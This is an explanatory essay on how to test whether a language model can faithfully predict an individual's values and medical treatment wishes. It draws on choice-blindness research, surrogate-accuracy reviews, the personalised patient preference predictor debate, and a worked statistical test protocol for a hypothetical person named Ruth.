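Suggestion is a more serious problem. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Most participants didn't notice the switch, an effect the researchers call choice blindness, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In a later survey, the researchers secretly reversed some of the participants' answers about moral issues, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

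People also endorse descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In the 1940s, Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality description and told them it came from their individual test results. They rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average. Ruth might be equally impressed by a model's description of her as someone who values honesty but knows when to be kind.

Even a conversation without advice can influence people. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, participants wrote advice on other people's real dilemmas and completed questionnaires about their values. Some discussed a dilemma with a language model instructed not to recommend an action or promote any value. The conversation still temporarily shifted their priorities towards values with a more personal focus.

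Ruth should therefore write down her own answers and reasons before seeing the model's. Weeks later, she could rate several unlabelled answers, including the model's, a generic one and one that contradicts what she wrote. Her endorsement is evidence of the model's faithfulness only if she accepts its answers more often than the others. If she changes her mind, the researcher can test her new answer with counterarguments, as with her weights for the questions.

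### How well models predict people's values

Language models have had trouble with much easier tests. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduced IndieValueCatalog, which turns 93,279 people's answers to the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". The researchers gave models up to 200 of a person's statements and had them choose that person's answers to 39 other questions. They tested the models on 800 people, using both coarse answers, which mostly recorded which side a person was on, and finer ones, which also recorded how strongly they held that view.

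| Method | Coarse answers matched | Fine answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Commonest answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Commonest answer among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on other people's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

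Jiang and colleagues emphasise that 200 statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost nine points on the coarse answers. But always guessing the most common answer worldwide was more accurate still, and even the best untrained model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached only 64.7%. The trained model's results show that the statements contained useful information. These models date from 2024, and survey answers are weak evidence of a person's commitments.

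*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) came closer to testing commitments. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 dilemmas in which values or obligations conflicted. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of their answers when given the full interview and 39.2% when given no information about them. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. With so few people, the study can't rule out that the interview improves accuracy by up to about three percentage points.

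To find out why the interviews didn't help, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 of the errors. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. A separate check, made without seeing anyone's answers, found relevant evidence for 52% of person-question pairs, but most of it was weak. This evidence favoured the person's actual choice in only 35% of those cases, while guessing the most common answer was right in 48%. In Funder's terms, the interviews rarely contained relevant behaviour. They revealed people's general tendencies but not how people would settle a particular conflict.

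A smaller group of errors came from misreading evidence. In these cases, GPT-5 tended to follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, while the real people were more pragmatic or accepted a loss.

Su and colleagues recommend asking people about past choices that resemble those the model must predict. They had already tried something similar with 26 participants, who answered four fixed questions on topics such as a rule they lived by and a time they broke it. Accuracy was 39.4% with those questions and 40.2% with the interviewer's own follow-ups, so the questions may need to be much closer to the target decisions. The test also used imaginary dilemmas, and without a retest it isn't clear how consistently people would have answered them.

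### What relatives know about a patient's wishes

Doctors have faced a version of this problem for decades. When patients can't decide for themselves, a relative or other proxy usually has to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. These decisions are rare and serious, and the patient may never have discussed them.

To test how well proxies know a patient's wishes, researchers ask people which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma, and have their proxies predict the answers separately. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, pooled 16 studies with 2,595 patient-proxy pairs and 19,526 answers. Proxies were right 68% of the time. Proxies chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning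 in the Context of Dementia* found a similar median accuracy of 71% for scenarios involving cognitive impairment, with a range from 33% to 100%. However, one of the studies it covers linked earlier discussions with better predictions.

Even these figures can overstate accuracy. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, proxies were right 96% of the time about whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients said yes, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18.

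*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared how well proxies and a crude rule predicted patients' treatment choices. The rule assumed that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It was right in 78.5% of cases and proxies in 78.4%, on scenarios that were probably easier than average. Knowing a patient closely for years may therefore add surprisingly little to knowing what most people want. Proxies also find it hard to set their own wishes aside, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*.

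### How stable those wishes are

Patients' wishes can change too. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

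Some of that increase would happen even if nobody changed their mind. If patients with a fixed view on a yes-or-no question gave the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time, about 18% would seem to change their minds over two rounds and 52% over seven. These mistakes can't explain all the changes, though, because changes were also related to recent hospital stays, distress and how well patients understood their illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes an earlier review, which found that about 30% of patients changed their preferences.

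Some wishes are more stable than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, 61% of frail older people gave a stable rating of how important it was to extend their lives. At least 80% gave stable ratings on each of five other matters, such as being comfortable. A model of Ruth might therefore predict her wish for comfort correctly for years, but its prediction about life support might be outdated after one hospital stay.

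### The personalised patient preference predictor

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing the P4, a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, such as emails and health records.

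The proposal attracted many critics. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, replied to those they knew of. One concern is that a prompt's politeness or wording can change a model's answer, which testers could detect by making irrelevant edits to the prompt. Another is that the model may fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp's team considers these technical problems that experiments can settle. They also argue that critics should compare the P4 with relatives, who are often wrong, rather than expect certainty.

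Marchegiani (2026) makes a stronger objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If Ruth's messages state what treatment she would want, her family can read them, with the date and context that fine-tuning would remove. If they don't, the model will produce a guess in her voice based on what people in general want. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find Ruth's relevant statements and show them word for word.

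In a case between these two, Ruth has never mentioned life support, but fifty remarks about her aunt's nursing home might together suggest what she would want. A model could combine those remarks better than a tired relative could. This is the strongest argument for the P4, but nobody has shown that a model can do it. In the study by Su and colleagues, indirect evidence of this kind was a worse guide than the most common answer.

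Tests so far have been indirect. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to train statistical models that predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of a person's choices between treatments after seeing some of their other choices. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page reports that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. A figure like this partly measures persuasion if participants see the recommendation before they choose.

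None of these tests used patients who had lost the ability to decide. As of April 2026, Earp's team had not completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, a researcher at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle was planning tests with patient data, but could check a prediction only if the patient survived and later confirmed it. Earp and colleagues note that this check is imperfect because the illness may have changed what the patient wants. They also suggest studying people who are likely to lose the ability to decide soon, and recording their wishes beforehand.

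### Predicting a choice and having the right to make it

Even if a model eventually predicted Ruth's treatment wishes correctly 95% of the time, it wouldn't follow that the model should decide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes two parts of the standard that proxies follow, the factual question of what the patient would have chosen and the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Accuracy helps only with the factual question. Shalowitz and colleagues also ask whether patients care more about which decision is made or about who makes it.

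*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for a patient. Of these, 21 supported using predictors of what the patient would choose. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. A common view was that proxies should still control how treatment decisions are made.

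The phrase "digital twin" makes it easy to confuse predicting a person's decisions with having the right to make them. Annoni and colleagues point out that twins are two separate individuals, however similar they are. An identical twin who knew Ruth's mind perfectly still couldn't consent to an operation for her unless Ruth or the law had given the twin that right. The same applies to a model. Ruth could ask doctors to consult the model, or she could choose her daughter to decide for her, knowing that her daughter will sometimes be wrong, and that choice would also express Ruth's values.

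Annoni and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "twin". The behaviourist reading requires only that the model produce what the person might plausibly say. The representational reading also requires it to draw on the information that shaped the person and to act from coherent values at work, at home and elsewhere. The phenomenal reading adds that it must have experiences like the person's. Annoni and colleagues conclude that current systems meet none of these standards. Questions about reasons and if-then patterns can test parts of the representational reading, but none of the tests here can show whether a model has experiences. A model that met all three standards would still need someone's permission to decide for Ruth.

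### A protocol for Ruth

Suppose a company claims that its model of Ruth follows her values when honesty, fairness and loyalty conflict with each other or with her own interests. A researcher with no stake in the result writes about 130 yes-or-no questions, varying what Ruth stands to lose, the people involved and who would find out. Ruth can also answer that she can't decide. If she says this for ten questions, the researcher checks separately whether the model is unsure about them, and scores the model on the rest.

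Ruth answers in short sessions before she sees any of the model's answers, and answers the same questions again a month later. The builder may give the model her answers to other conflicts. Ten is a reasonable minimum, because accuracy in Cheng's study rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

Her first answers are the main criterion, and the second round measures her consistency. The two baselines are the most common answer among twenty retired teachers of her age and the same language model given only demographic facts about her. Her daughter also predicts the answers, because the daughter is the person the model might advise or replace.

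The number of questions depends on how large a lead the researcher wants to be able to detect:

n = ((1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²)) / d)²

Here d is the model's expected lead over the baseline, and s is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. The researcher needs 120 questions if d is 15 points and s is 0.35, or 233 if d is 10 points and s is 0.30.

The researcher publishes the rules for failure before running the model.

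| Part of the test | Amount | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|
| All scored conflicts | 120 questions | Its lead over the better baseline could plausibly be zero |
| Conflicts where Ruth twice disagreed with most of the teachers | Perhaps 36 of the 120 | It gets fewer than 24 of the 36 right |
| Edited questions | 30 with relevant edits and 30 with irrelevant ones | Irrelevant edits change its answers as often as relevant ones |
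| Real past decisions | About 10 | It gets no more right than someone who always predicts the usual choice |
| Unlabelled answers with reasons | 20 questions | Ruth endorses its reasons no more often than generic ones |
| Acts that Ruth says she would never do, and has refused to do in real life | 5 acts, with 100 runs each | It agrees to any of them |

Random guessing would get at least 24 of 36 yes-or-no questions right only about 3% of the time. A model that never agrees to an act in 100 runs could still plausibly agree to it up to 3% of the time. Ten past decisions are too few for a reliable percentage, so the researcher should also publish each decision with the model's prediction.

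Suppose the baseline, which is the teachers' most common answer, matches Ruth on 72 of the 120 questions and the model matches her on 84. The model is right on 20 questions that the baseline gets wrong, and wrong on 8 that the baseline gets right. It passes on the full set because its lead is 10 percentage points, with a plausible range from about 1.5 to 18.5. But it fails because it gets only 14 of the 36 unusual answers right. The model has learned something about Ruth, but on questions where she consistently differs from people like her, it usually gives their answer.

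If Ruth contradicts herself on a third of the questions in the second round, the researcher should call the result inconclusive, because her answers are not stable enough to score the model against. A model meant to advise on her medical care would need a separate set of treatment questions, and Ruth would have to answer them again after any serious illness.
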